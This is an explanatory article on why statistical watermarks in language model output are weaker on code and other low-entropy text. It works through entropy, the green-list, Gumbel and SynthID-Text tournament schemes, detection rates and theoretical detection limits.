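# Why AI Watermarks Are Weaker on Code and Other Predictable Text, and What This Means for Proving Where AI Output Came From

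## How does a text watermark work, and what does entropy measure?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a company hides in its language model's word choices, so that software with the right key can later recognise the text as machine-written. Wherever several words would work about equally well, the watermarking software influences which one appears. The choices look random to a reader, but over a few hundred words they form a pattern that a computer can measure.

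A text watermark depends on the model having a choice of what to write next. An essay offers many such choices, but a short computer program offers few, because changing most of its symbols would stop it from running. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, is the usual measure of how much choice a text leaves. Low entropy largely explains why detectors miss watermarks in source code, formulas and quotations more often than in ordinary prose.

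### Other evidence about origin

Watermarks are one kind of evidence about where content came from. The alternatives are signed metadata, the provider's own records, and classifiers that guess from style.

Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record attached to a file. Under an open standard called Content Credentials (C2PA), which camera makers and photo-editing programs also use, the software that makes a picture adds a signed record that it did so. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes such a credential for the image files that its Claude models produce, and points out that the picture itself doesn't change. Because the record is separate from the picture, it can be lost. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that re-saving a file, converting it or taking a screenshot can remove the record. A paragraph copied into an email does not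 carry the record at all.

A provider could also keep every output in a database and look up any text that someone asks about. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), considered this for OpenAI's GPT models and thought it might be necessary in cases involving law enforcement. He objected to it as a general solution because it is hard to answer such queries without revealing how other people have used the model, and because a match means little when anyone would have written the same text, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

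Classifiers such as Pangram look for habits of phrasing and need neither a key nor the provider's help. In principle they work on any model's text, but Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that they do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. OpenAI withdrew its classifier after six months because of low accuracy. A watermark detector does not depend on machine prose sounding different from human prose, an advantage that matters more as models improve. But it can find only watermarks for which it has the key, so it cannot identify text from a model whose operator never added one.

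By the early 2000s, researchers were hiding marks in finished text with rule-based edits, such as swapping synonyms. The present methods go back to 2022, when Aaronson, on leave at OpenAI, proposed replacing the random numbers that settle a model's word choices with numbers computed from a secret key. An OpenAI engineer built a prototype that gave a reasonable signal after a few hundred tokens. OpenAI never deployed the method, partly for fear that customers would dislike it and leave, as Aaronson recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025). In January 2023, *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green-list scheme, which much of the later research takes as its starting point. Google DeepMind deployed SynthID-Text, which is very similar to Aaronson's method, in its Gemini chatbot after a live trial on about 20 million responses,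 in which Dathathri and colleagues found no significant difference in users' ratings. European Union law began to require marks on AI-generated content in August 2026. Anthropic announced that month that it would use a version of SynthID-Text, and OpenAI announced text watermarking for the EU in October, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*.

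### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or some other symbol, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 or more of them. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

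p(k) = exp(logit of k) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. Ordinary software then samples from it, which means drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, and adds that token to the text. The cycle then repeats. Because sampling happens outside the neural network, a company can add a watermark without retraining the model.

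A setting called temperature changes the distribution before the software draws a token. The software divides every logit by the temperature, so a value below 1 favours the most likely token more strongly and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 changes these to roughly 0.91 and 0.09, while a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 0.9999. Temperature zero means always taking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, discard unlikely candidates. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total.

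### Entropy

Claude Shannon introduced entropy into information theory in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty. For a next-token distribution the formula is

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

with the sum running over all tokens and the result in bits. The term −log₂ p(k) measures how surprising token k would be, and the formula averages that surprise over the tokens that might come up.

Suppose that only four tokens are possible and all are equally likely. Each has probability 1/4 and a surprise of 2 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits. Now suppose that only two tokens are possible, one with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. The first has a surprise of only 0.0145 bits. The second has a surprise of 6.64 bits, but it rarely appears, so it adds little to the average. The entropy is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. About 25 positions like this together have as much entropy as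 one choice among four equally likely tokens.

Entropy in this sense depends on the model and its settings as well as the text. In the 0.99/0.01 case, raising the temperature to 2 increases the entropy from 0.08 to about 0.44 bits. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can lower the entropy further.

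For a sentence that leaves a choice, take Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "grey" or "overcast", and few readers would care which. It will not be "sugary". For a line of code, take one that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use:

`for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`

This line, in the style of the C programming language, adds up the numbers in a list. After `for (i=0; i<n;`, the loop needs a step, which is conventionally written `i++`, though `++i` or `i+=1` would also work. The programmer has no choice about the closing bracket that follows or the `i` inside the square brackets. Most of the choice is in the names. The programmer could have written `total` instead of `sum` or `values` instead of `array`, but only if earlier lines had not already set those names.

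*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, a Python function that checks whether every number in a list is below a threshold `t`. The test inside the loop can be written `elem >= t` or, with another variable name, `t <= k`. The next line has to be `return False`, because with `break` there instead, the function would return `True` for every list.

Prose can be just as predictable as code. Kirchenbauer and colleagues pair their line of code with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", where the first few words determine the rest. A person and a machine would complete either one the same way, so the finished text contains almost no evidence of which one wrote it.

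### The green-list watermark, step by step

The scheme adds a few operations between the logits and the draw. In the version with a secret key, each new token comes about as follows:

1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. The software feeds the last few tokens, together with the key, into a hash function. This turns them into a number that looks random but comes out the same whenever the inputs are the same.
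3. That number seeds a pseudorandom generator, which splits the whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share of the tokens, written γ (gamma), often one half.
4. The software adds a constant bias, δ (delta), to the logit of every green token and applies softmax.
5. It draws the next token from the altered distribution.

The split changes with the context, so a word that is green after one phrase may be red after another. Suppose two of the four equally likely tokens from the entropy example are green and two are red. Setting δ = 2 multiplies the weight of each green token relative to the red ones by e², or about 7.4, which raises the chance of picking a green token from 50% to 88%.

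Kirchenbauer and colleagues first describe a stricter version that bans red tokens altogether. It is easy to analyse but produces poor text, since a ban might rule out "Obama" after "Barack". Under the softer rule, a token that the model considers almost certain is usually chosen even when it is red, which preserves the quality of the text but leaves little trace of the watermark at that position.

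If the hash uses only one preceding token, an attacker who collects enough output can tabulate which tokens tend to follow which and reconstruct part of the lists. Hashing five makes this harder, but changing a single word then also scrambles the lists for the next five positions, which makes the watermark easier to damage. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest hashing two or three tokens for the simple scheme, while Dathathri and colleagues used four in their experiments with SynthID-Text.

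SynthID-Text keeps the hashing step but replaces the bias with a different way of drawing the token. In its standard setting it is distortion-free for a single response, meaning that the model's output probabilities are unchanged when averaged over all keys. It therefore relies on randomness already present in sampling, which requires a temperature above zero. The green-list scheme can work even under greedy decoding, because the bias may change which token has the highest logit. Sampling settings can matter in deployed products too. Anthropic warns that six of its older models may not carry the watermark reliably when a user changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default.

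### Counting green tokens

Detection does not require the language model. The detector needs the text, the key and the rule for making the lists. It goes through the text token by token, recomputes the green list at each position from the tokens before it, and counts how many tokens are green. In text by someone who knows nothing of the lists, a token should be green with probability γ. The z-score expresses how far the count G lies above that expectation for a text of T tokens:

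z = (G − γT) / √(T γ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5, a 200-token text without a watermark would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A detector that requires z > 4 therefore needs at least 129 green tokens to flag the text. The watermarked texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated at this length with δ = 2 averaged 159.5, a z-score of about 8.4. A much shorter passage can be enough when the model has many plausible next tokens to choose from. In one of their examples with γ = 0.25, a 36-token text contained 28 green tokens instead of the expected 9, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

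A detector's performance is measured by its false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts it wrongly reports as marked, and its detection rate, the share of marked texts it finds. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical false positive rate of 2.28% at z > 2, or one unmarked text in 44. At z > 4, the rate is about 0.003%, or about one in 30,000.

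How much detection a stricter threshold costs depends on the strength of the mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran the test on roughly 500 news-style texts per setting, each about 200 tokens long, from the small open model OPT-1.3B. With half the vocabulary green, the detection rates were:

| Bias δ | Detected at z > 4 | Detected at z > 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
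| 5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |

A large δ makes detection easy but pushes the model towards words that it would otherwise have passed over, and the text can suffer.

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, which varies between papers. Dathathri and colleagues report results at a false positive rate of 1%, while Lee and colleagues allow up to 5% in their tests on code, or up to 50 false alarms per 1,000 human-written programs.

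The very low theoretical rates also warrant some caution. A test on 500 human texts cannot confirm a rate of one in 30,000. That figure is calculated by assuming that the tokens of unmarked text turn green independently of one another, which is not true when text repeats itself. If the key happens to make "Obama" green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name forty times will collect forty green tokens from that one chance assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. The same precaution makes sense for programs, which often repeat short sequences of symbols.

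### Yes/no marks and payloads

The watermarks described so far can only show whether a text carries a particular key's mark. Anthropic uses a watermark of this type and says that neither the mark nor the key contains anything about the user, the organisation or the conversation. Other designs carry a payload, which is a short message such as the identifier of a model version. Lu and colleagues list two extensions of the green-list scheme from 2023 that carry a payload. A 10-bit payload can distinguish 1,024 messages.

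The extra information makes the watermark harder to detect. In one simple design, each message has its own key and the detector tries every key. With 1,024 messages, any of the 1,024 tests could raise a false alarm, so each test must be stricter to keep the overall false positive rate the same. In the 200-token example, the threshold would rise from 4 to about 5.4, and the text would need 139 green tokens instead of 129.

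## Why does predictable text carry a weaker mark?

The green-list bias has little effect when the model gives one token a probability close to 1. The hash function assigns colours without regard to meaning, so that token is green about half the time, as in unmarked text.

### How much signal one token adds

The effect is easy to calculate when there are only a few candidate tokens. In this example, the green list is half the vocabulary (γ = 0.5), the bias is δ = 2, and we assume each candidate is green with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The candidates are not quite independent in the real scheme, because exactly half of the vocabulary is green, but with 50,000 tokens this makes no practical difference to a handful of candidates.

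Adding 2 to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e², or about 7.39. Suppose the model has four equally likely candidates and k of them are green. The green ones have a combined weight of 7.39k and the red ones have 4 − k, so the chance of a green choice is

7.39k / (7.39k + 4 − k)

With two green and two red tokens this gives the 88% mentioned earlier. The average over all keys has to include the other colourings too:

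| Green tokens among the four | Probability of this colouring | Chance of a green choice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0.711 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0.881 | 0.330 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 0.957 | 0.239 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1 | 0.063 |

The products add up to 0.810. Unmarked text would give 0.5, so a position like this adds 0.310 extra green tokens to the count on average.

Now take two candidates with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. There are four colourings, each with probability 1/4:

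- Both tokens are green, and the choice is certain to be green.
- Both are red, and the choice is certain to be red.
- Only the likely token is green. The chance of a green choice is 0.99 × 7.39 / (0.99 × 7.39 + 0.01) = 0.9986.
- Only the unlikely token is green. The chance is 0.01 × 7.39 / (0.01 × 7.39 + 0.99) = 0.0695.

The average is (1 + 0 + 0.9986 + 0.0695) / 4 = 0.5170. This is 0.0170 above chance, an excess about 18 times smaller than with four equal candidates. Nearly all of that excess comes from the last colouring, where the bias raises the unlikely token's probability from 1% to 7%.

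To turn a surplus into a length of text, write ε for the average surplus per token. After T tokens the expected surplus is εT, while the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text is 0.5√T. The expected z-score is therefore

z = εT / (0.5√T) = 2ε√T

and it reaches 4 when T = (2/ε)². For the four equal candidates, (2/0.3098)² is about 42 tokens. For the 0.99/0.01 split, (2/0.01702)² is about 13,800. The same steps give the other rows of this table, in which every position of the text has the same distribution:

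| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Expected green share | Tokens for an expected z of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.810 | 42 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.690 | 111 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.609 | 337 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.517 | 13,800 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.502 | 1.2 million |

At these lengths, the average watermarked text just reaches the threshold, so about half would score below it. Detecting 95% of watermarked texts takes roughly 73 tokens per text with four equally likely candidates and 27,500 with the 0.99/0.01 split.

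Predictability weakens the mark much more than the entropy figures suggest. Twenty-five positions with a 0.99/0.01 split have the same total entropy as one choice among four equally likely tokens, but the detector needs about 330 of them to get equally strong evidence, because each extra token also adds random variation to the count. When the signal per token falls by a factor of 18, the text has to be 18², or about 330, times as long.

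### The spike-entropy bound

Real text mixes many different distributions. To cover the general case, Kirchenbauer and colleagues defined a measure of their own, spike entropy:

S(p, m) = Σ p(k) / (1 + m·p(k))

Like Shannon's entropy, it is low when one token dominates and high when the probabilities are spread out. The formula divides each probability by an amount that grows with the probability itself, so a single tall spike loses the most. The number m depends on the watermark's settings. With α = e^δ,

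m = (1 − γ)(α − 1) / (1 + γ(α − 1))

which is 0.762 for γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. If one token is certain, the spike entropy is 1/1.762, or 0.568. If the probability is spread evenly over a very large number of tokens, it approaches 1.

Their theorem says that if the average spike entropy of a text of T tokens is at least S*, the expected number of green tokens is at least

γα / (1 + γ(α − 1)) × T × S*

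For the same settings, this is 0.881 × T × S*. The factor 0.881 is the green share that the bias would achieve with unlimited equally good candidates, and the spike entropy scales it down when there are fewer. When every token is certain, the guaranteed green share is 0.881 × 0.568 = 0.5, which is no better than chance. For four equal candidates, the guaranteed share is 0.740 and the exact share is 0.810. For the 0.99/0.01 split, the guaranteed share is 0.506 and the exact share is 0.517.

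The news-style texts in their experiment had an average spike entropy of 0.807. At that value, the lower bound is 142.2 green tokens out of 200, and they counted an average of 159.5. If every text had behaved like the average one, the detector would have missed about one in two million at z > 4, but it missed 1.6%. All the misses were in the most predictable quarter of the texts, those with the lowest spike entropy, and the detector found all 375 of the others.

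Two of the published detection failures are ordinary sports journalism. In one, the model reproduced a memorized quotation from a footballer almost word for word. The spike entropy was 0.58, barely above the minimum, and the z-score was −1.13. The other was a series of ice hockey updates full of dates and times in a fixed format, with a spike entropy of 0.62 and a z-score of 2.40. Normal-looking English can therefore carry almost no mark.

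For a collection of low-entropy texts, Lu and colleagues used an average spike entropy of 0.607. At that value, the bound falls to about 107 green tokens in 200, below the 129 needed for z > 4. Because this is only a lower bound, detection may still succeed, but the theory no longer guarantees it. The shape of the distribution they fitted is perhaps more informative than its average. Half of the tokens have a spike entropy within 0.001 of the minimum, and only about 6% are above 0.8. Such a text consists mostly of forced tokens, with a few real choices scattered among them.

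Ordinary tasks show a milder version of the same pattern. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) measured the next-token distributions of Llama and Mistral models on routine tasks. In over 90% of those distributions, the most likely token had a probability of at least one half. Prose also gets much of its watermark from a minority of positions.

### A 200-token program

Consider a program of 200 tokens in which 180 are nearly forced, with a 0.99/0.01 split, and 20 are free choices among four equal candidates. The free ones might be variable names or words in a comment. The expected number of green tokens is

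180 × 0.5170 + 20 × 0.8098 = 93.06 + 16.20 = 109.26

The program's expected count of green tokens is 9.26 above chance. Dividing that by the standard deviation of 7.07 gives an expected z-score of about 1.3. The program has roughly a 0.3% chance of reaching the 129 green tokens needed to meet a z-score threshold of 4. If all 200 tokens were free, the expected count would be 162 and the expected z-score about 8.8.

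The forced tokens lower the expected z-score here. They add only 3 green tokens to the surplus, while the 20 free tokens add more than 6, and they triple the standard deviation from the 2.24 it would be for the free tokens alone. A detector that could identify the 20 free tokens and count only those would have an expected z-score of 6.20 / 2.24, or about 2.8. Detectors that count selectively try to do this, but they first need an estimate of each token's entropy.

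Counting only the free tokens removes noise, but the z-score of 2.8 is still below the threshold of 4 because 20 choices provide limited evidence. With the same mixture of tokens, the average program would have to be about 1,870 tokens long to reach the threshold if the detector counted every token, and about 420 tokens long if it counted only the free ones.

### Aaronson's exponential sampling

Predictable text weakens watermarks in the same way even when the scheme leaves the model's average probabilities unchanged, so the problem is not limited to schemes that change them, such as the green-list scheme. Aaronson's method, also known as Gumbel sampling, is the oldest scheme that leaves them unchanged.

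At each step, the software uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number U(k) between 0 and 1 for every token k in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the largest U(k)^(1/p(k)), where p(k) is the model's probability for token k. This is equivalent to giving every token a timer that rings after −ln U(k) / p(k) units of time and choosing the token whose timer rings first. The average wait is 1/p(k), which is 4 units for a token with probability 0.25 and 100 units for one with probability 0.01. Because the waiting times are exponentially distributed, token k's timer rings first with probability exactly p(k), so the model's output probabilities stay the same when averaged over all keys.

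The detector recomputes U for each token in the text. These numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text but tend to be close to 1 in marked text, because a high U makes the timer ring early. To emphasise values near 1, the detector gives each token the score −ln(1 − U), which is 0.69 for U = 0.5 and 4.6 for U = 0.99. In unmarked text the score has a mean and standard deviation of 1.

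How far the score rises depends on the probability of the chosen token. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, derive the expected score of a token that had probability p:

ψ(1 + 1/p) − ψ(1)

Here ψ is the digamma function. When 1/p is a whole number n, the formula reduces to the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. A token that is certain to appear has p = 1 and an expected score of 1, the same as in unmarked text. A token with probability 1/2 scores 1.5 on average, one with probability 1/4 scores 2.08, and one with probability 1/100 scores 5.19.

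Four equal candidates therefore give a gain of 1.08 per token. For the 0.99/0.01 split the average score is

0.99 × 1.0065 + 0.01 × 5.187 = 1.048

and the gain is 0.048, about 22 times smaller. Most of even this gain comes from the rare occasions when the unlikely token wins. It appears once in a hundred positions and supplies 87% of the signal.

Because the standard deviation per token is 1, the expected z-score is the gain times √T. Reaching an expected z-score of 4 takes about 14 tokens with four equal candidates and about 6,900 with the 0.99/0.01 split, although the z-score is a rough guide for a text as short as 14 tokens. The green-list scheme needs more tokens in both cases. The 200-token program would have an expected z-score of 2.1, compared with 1.3 under the green-list scheme, while 200 free tokens would have 15.3.

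In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson said that one could prove how many tokens a detector needs as a function of the average entropy. He later stated a lower bound on the total score without publishing a proof. Li and colleagues proved it and added an upper bound. Converted to bits, their bounds mean that each bit of entropy raises the expected score by between 0.45 and 0.69. The expected gain in this scheme therefore follows Shannon's entropy closely, unlike in the green-list scheme. The length problem remains, because a detector that adds up scores also adds up the noise from tokens with no entropy.

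A low temperature can create this problem in prose. Li and colleagues tested the scheme on 400-token texts from OPT-1.3B at a temperature of 0.3. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected 87.8% of the texts and missed about one in eight, even though nobody had edited them.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Dathathri and colleagues designed a different distortion-free method for SynthID-Text, which they call tournament sampling. It chooses each token in a knockout competition with several rounds, or layers:

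1. Using the key and the last few tokens, the software assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each layer. These values look like coin flips.
2. It draws a set of candidates from the model's next-token distribution. The same token can come up more than once.
3. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first-layer value goes through, and a tie is settled at random.
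4. The winners meet in new pairs, with the second-layer values deciding, and so on until one token is left.

The detector looks up each token's values and averages them over all positions and layers. The average should be 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text, because tokens with a value of 1 tend to win.

The method needs entropy because a match leaves a signal only when its two candidates are different tokens. In that case, the winner has a 1 unless both candidates have a 0, so its chance of having a 1 is 3/4. If both candidates are the same token, that token wins whatever its value, and the chance is only 1/2.

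Two independent draws both produce token k with probability p(k)², so they match with probability Σp², known as the collision probability. They differ with probability 1 − Σp². The expected value of the winner is therefore

½ × Σp² + ¾ × (1 − Σp²) = ½ + (1 − Σp²) / 4

With four equal candidates, Σp² is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, and the winner averages 0.6875. With the 0.99/0.01 split, Σp² is 0.9801 + 0.0001 = 0.9802. The candidates differ in fewer than 2% of matches, and the winner averages 0.505. If one token is certain, the candidates never differ. Li and colleagues show a closely related result for Aaronson's scheme, where the gain per token is exactly 1 − Σp² if the detector uses ln U as the score.

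Adding layers helps, up to a point. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30. Drawing every candidate would then take more than a billion draws per token, but the software can get the same distribution by adjusting the probabilities directly. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. If q is the total probability of the tokens with a 1 in a given layer, that layer multiplies the probability of each of those tokens by 2 − q and the probability of every other token by 1 − q.

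Each layer concentrates the probability on fewer tokens, which leaves the next layer less choice. With four equal candidates, the first layer raises the expected value by 0.188 above chance and the second by 0.176. According to a theorem from the SynthID-Text supplement that Feng and colleagues restate, the expected collision probability rises with every layer unless one token was certain from the start. They describe the remaining entropy as a budget, which their own scheme has to divide between two watermarks in the same text, one that survives editing and one that breaks under it.

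In the *Nature* paper on SynthID-Text, Dathathri and colleagues name text length and the entropy of the model's distribution as two main influences on detection. They explain that the tournament cannot favour higher-scoring tokens if a model almost always gives the same response to a prompt. They also found that SynthID-Text's advantage over Gumbel sampling was larger when entropy was low, for instance at lower temperatures, so a scheme's design affects how well it works on predictable text.

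They also note that the tournament runs after settings such as top-k and top-p have removed unlikely candidates, which can turn a nearly forced token into a completely forced one. With top-p at 0.95, a token with probability 0.99 is the only candidate left, and the small signal from the 0.99/0.01 split disappears.

*MirrorMark* (2026) derives a detector's error rate from the next-token entropy for text generated with Gumbel sampling, and from the collision probability at each layer for text generated with tournament sampling. Both estimates were close to the error rates measured on generated text, which gives the theory some experimental support.

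Anthropic, whose Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, gives its users a similar explanation. After "2 + 2 =" the next token has a clear best choice, and after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" only "Mathematica" is right. Code generally has less watermarking than some other kinds of text for the same reason, though comments and other arbitrary wording can still carry it. Anthropic says that the watermark "isn't applied" where an exact output is required. A tournament needs no special rule for this, because when all the candidates are the same token, that token wins whatever the values are.

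### Why a stronger bias can break code

When the next token is almost certain, a distortion-free scheme has little room to improve. Tsur and colleagues studied distortion-free schemes that score each token as 0 or 1. If the most likely token can have a probability as high as λ, the best gain such a scheme can guarantee is proportional to 1 − λ. For a large vocabulary, this gain is about (1 − λ)/2, or 0.005 when λ = 0.99. A single tournament layer already comes very close to that.

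The green-list scheme gains 0.017 at the same position, more than three times as much, because it is free to distort. With δ = 2 it raises the average chance of the unlikely token from 1% to 2.3%. A larger δ buys more signal in the same way. The following table gives the effect on the 0.99/0.01 split and on the 200-token program:

| Bias δ | Chance of the unlikely token | Unlikely tokens among the 180 | Expected z of the program |
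|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no watermark) | 1.0% | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 15.5% | 27.9 | 5.0 |

At δ = 5, the average program finally exceeds the threshold of 4, but it also contains about 28 tokens that the model had given a probability of 1%, instead of about 2.

Some of these would be harmless, such as `++i` in place of `i++`. Others would be errors, like the `break` that should have been `return False`. A few odd words leave an essay readable, but one wrong symbol can stop a program from running or, worse, let it run and return the wrong answer. Averages over a whole text can hide this difference. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that where a token is nearly certain, their soft rule has very little effect on perplexity, a common measure of how well a text fits a model's predictions. Perplexity is a reasonable standard for prose, but with δ = 2 the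 example program still contains about two more unlikely tokens than it would without a watermark, and a programmer may have to find and fix both. *CATMark* (2025) also warns that changing a confident prediction can damage a program's functional correctness.

Greedy decoding makes the trade-off abrupt. The logits of two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 differ by ln 99, or about 4.6. If δ is smaller than that, the model always picks the likely token, so the watermark adds no signal and does no damage at that position. If δ is larger, the model picks the unlikely token whenever it is green and the likely one is red, which happens in a quarter of cases.

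SynthID-Text has a setting that makes a similar exchange. With more than two candidates in each match, the watermark becomes stronger but the scheme is no longer distortion-free. For the 0.99/0.01 split, using four candidates instead of two would roughly double the first layer's gain, from 0.005 to 0.010, and raise the unlikely token's chance in that layer from 1% to 1.5%. Dathathri and colleagues report that this setting reduces quality less than the green-list scheme does at the same detection rate. Google deployed the distortion-free version in Gemini.

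Tests on working code are consistent with the arithmetic. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) compares Aaronson's scheme with the green-list scheme on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with automatic tests. Without a watermark, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 12.8% of the HumanEval problems and 18.0% of the MBPP problems. The experiment used seven versions of each watermark, which differed in how many preceding tokens they hashed. With Aaronson's scheme, the HumanEval score was 12.8% every time and the MBPP score stayed between 17.8% and 18.2%. With the green-list scheme, the scores averaged 10.1% on HumanEval and 16.1% on MBPP.

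The individual results are noisy. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the worst green-list score, 6.7%, means 11 solved problems instead of 21, and another version of the same scheme matched the unmarked model. Still, none of the seven versions beat the unmarked model on either collection, and all of them did worse on MBPP. The steady scores under Aaronson's scheme are expected from a distortion-free method, but they would also result from sampling with so little randomness that the programs carried hardly any mark. A test on code therefore has to measure detection as well as correctness.

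## Could any watermark avoid the problem?

If a model is certain to write a particular text, no watermark can mark that text without changing it. In theory, about 10 to 20 bits of entropy in the whole output are enough for a detector with a false positive rate between one in a thousand and one in a million, but practical schemes need far more.

### When only one text is possible

Suppose a user asks for the first ten prime numbers, separated by commas, and the model assigns probability 1 to one answer. A distortion-free watermark must keep that answer's average probability over all keys at 1. No probability can exceed 1, so the answer must have probability 1 under every key. The watermarked answer is therefore identical to the unwatermarked one, and to the list a person would write.

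A detector uses only the text and the key. Whatever its rule is, it will flag this list of primes under a certain share of keys, and that share is both its detection rate and its false positive rate for the list. If it flags 1% of the watermarked copies, it also flags 1% of the copies people wrote out themselves.

### A limit for every distortion-free scheme

The argument extends to texts that are likely but not certain. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes the text y, and let K be the secret information that the generator and the detector share. The detector can use any rule, provided that it flags each fixed text written without knowledge of K with probability at most α. For a distortion-free watermark,

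detection rate ≤ Σ min(p(y), α)

with the sum running over all possible texts.

The proof starts from the detection rate, which is the sum, over all texts y, of the probability that the model writes y and the detector flags it. That probability is at most p(y), the probability that the model writes y at all. It is also at most α, because the detector flags y for at most a share α of the values of K, whoever wrote it. So each term in the sum is at most the smaller of p(y) and α.

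*Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) derived this limit for one kind of detector. *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to all detectors and all watermarking schemes within a very general framework. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that designers cannot raise the limit by choosing a different distribution for K.

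For a model with eight equally likely answers and a false positive rate of 0.001, each term in the sum is 0.001, so no scheme can detect more than 0.8% of the marked answers. A simple scheme reaches this limit. Its key is a random number from 1 to 1,000. If the key is between 1 and 8, the software gives the answer with that number, and otherwise it picks one of the eight at random. The detector flags an answer only when its number equals the key, so it flags a human copy of any given answer for one key in 1,000 and a marked answer for eight keys in 1,000. The other 992 keys can't be used for detection, because assigning a second key to any answer would double that answer's false positive rate.

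He and colleagues use the same construction when the probabilities are unequal. In their example, three tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and α is 1/4. The best possible scheme detects 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6, or two thirds, of the marked tokens, and the third it misses comes entirely from the two likelier tokens.

The proof allows K to be something other than a key, such as the provider's database of past outputs. Aaronson's objection about common texts applies to such a database. To stay within the limit α, the provider would have to ignore most matches on texts that the model often produces.

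### How many bits a detector needs

With N equally likely outputs, the limit is Nα, which reaches 100% when N = 1/α. The output then has log₂(1/α) bits of entropy, or about 10 bits for a false positive rate of one in a thousand and 20 bits for one in a million. These are totals for the whole output, however long it is.

Average entropy can be misleading when the outputs are not equally likely. Perfect detection requires every output to have a probability of at most α. Suppose a model gives a standard answer half of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among 2⁴⁰ other texts. The entropy is 21 bits, but at α = 0.001 no distortion-free scheme can detect more than 50.1% of the outputs, because almost all copies of the standard answer go undetected.

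This difficulty fades in long texts made up of many independent choices, where nearly every output is about as surprising as the average one. According to *Distributional Information Embedding* (2025), for a watermark to carry a message in such texts, the total entropy must be at least log₂(1/α) plus the number of message bits, where α is the false positive rate. A 10-bit model identifier with a false positive rate of one in a thousand would therefore need about 20 bits of entropy.

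The 200-token program from the previous section, with 20 free choices and 180 nearly forced tokens, has about 54.5 bits of entropy. Even its most likely version has only about a one in 7 trillion chance of being generated. The general limit therefore allows a scheme to detect every copy at a false positive rate of one in a trillion. The green-list detector misses nearly all such programs, even at a far higher false positive rate.

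An ideal scheme would treat the whole program as one choice. It would divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible program, with each segment's length equal to its program's probability. The key would determine a random point on the line, and the software would write the program whose segment contains that point. The detector would check whether the point lies in the segment of the program it receives.

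This is hard to do in practice. The detector would have to know where the segment lies, which depends on the model's probabilities and usually on the user's prompt. He and colleagues show that a detector can work without the model if the shared random sequence is adapted to the model's probabilities, but the detector then has to obtain that sequence. They list this in their 2024 paper as one of three practical obstacles. The others are that models write token by token without a fixed length, and that the number of possible texts grows exponentially. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ sequences of 200 tokens. Editing is also a problem, because changing a single symbol would make the program fail an exact match.

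Practical schemes avoid these difficulties by scoring each token separately and adding up the scores, but forced tokens then contribute noise. If a program contains 20 choices among four equally likely tokens and every other token is completely forced, Aaronson's detector would have an expected z-score of 1.5 when the program is 200 tokens long and 0.5 when it is 2,000 tokens long. The general limit is the same at both lengths, because both programs have 40 bits of entropy.

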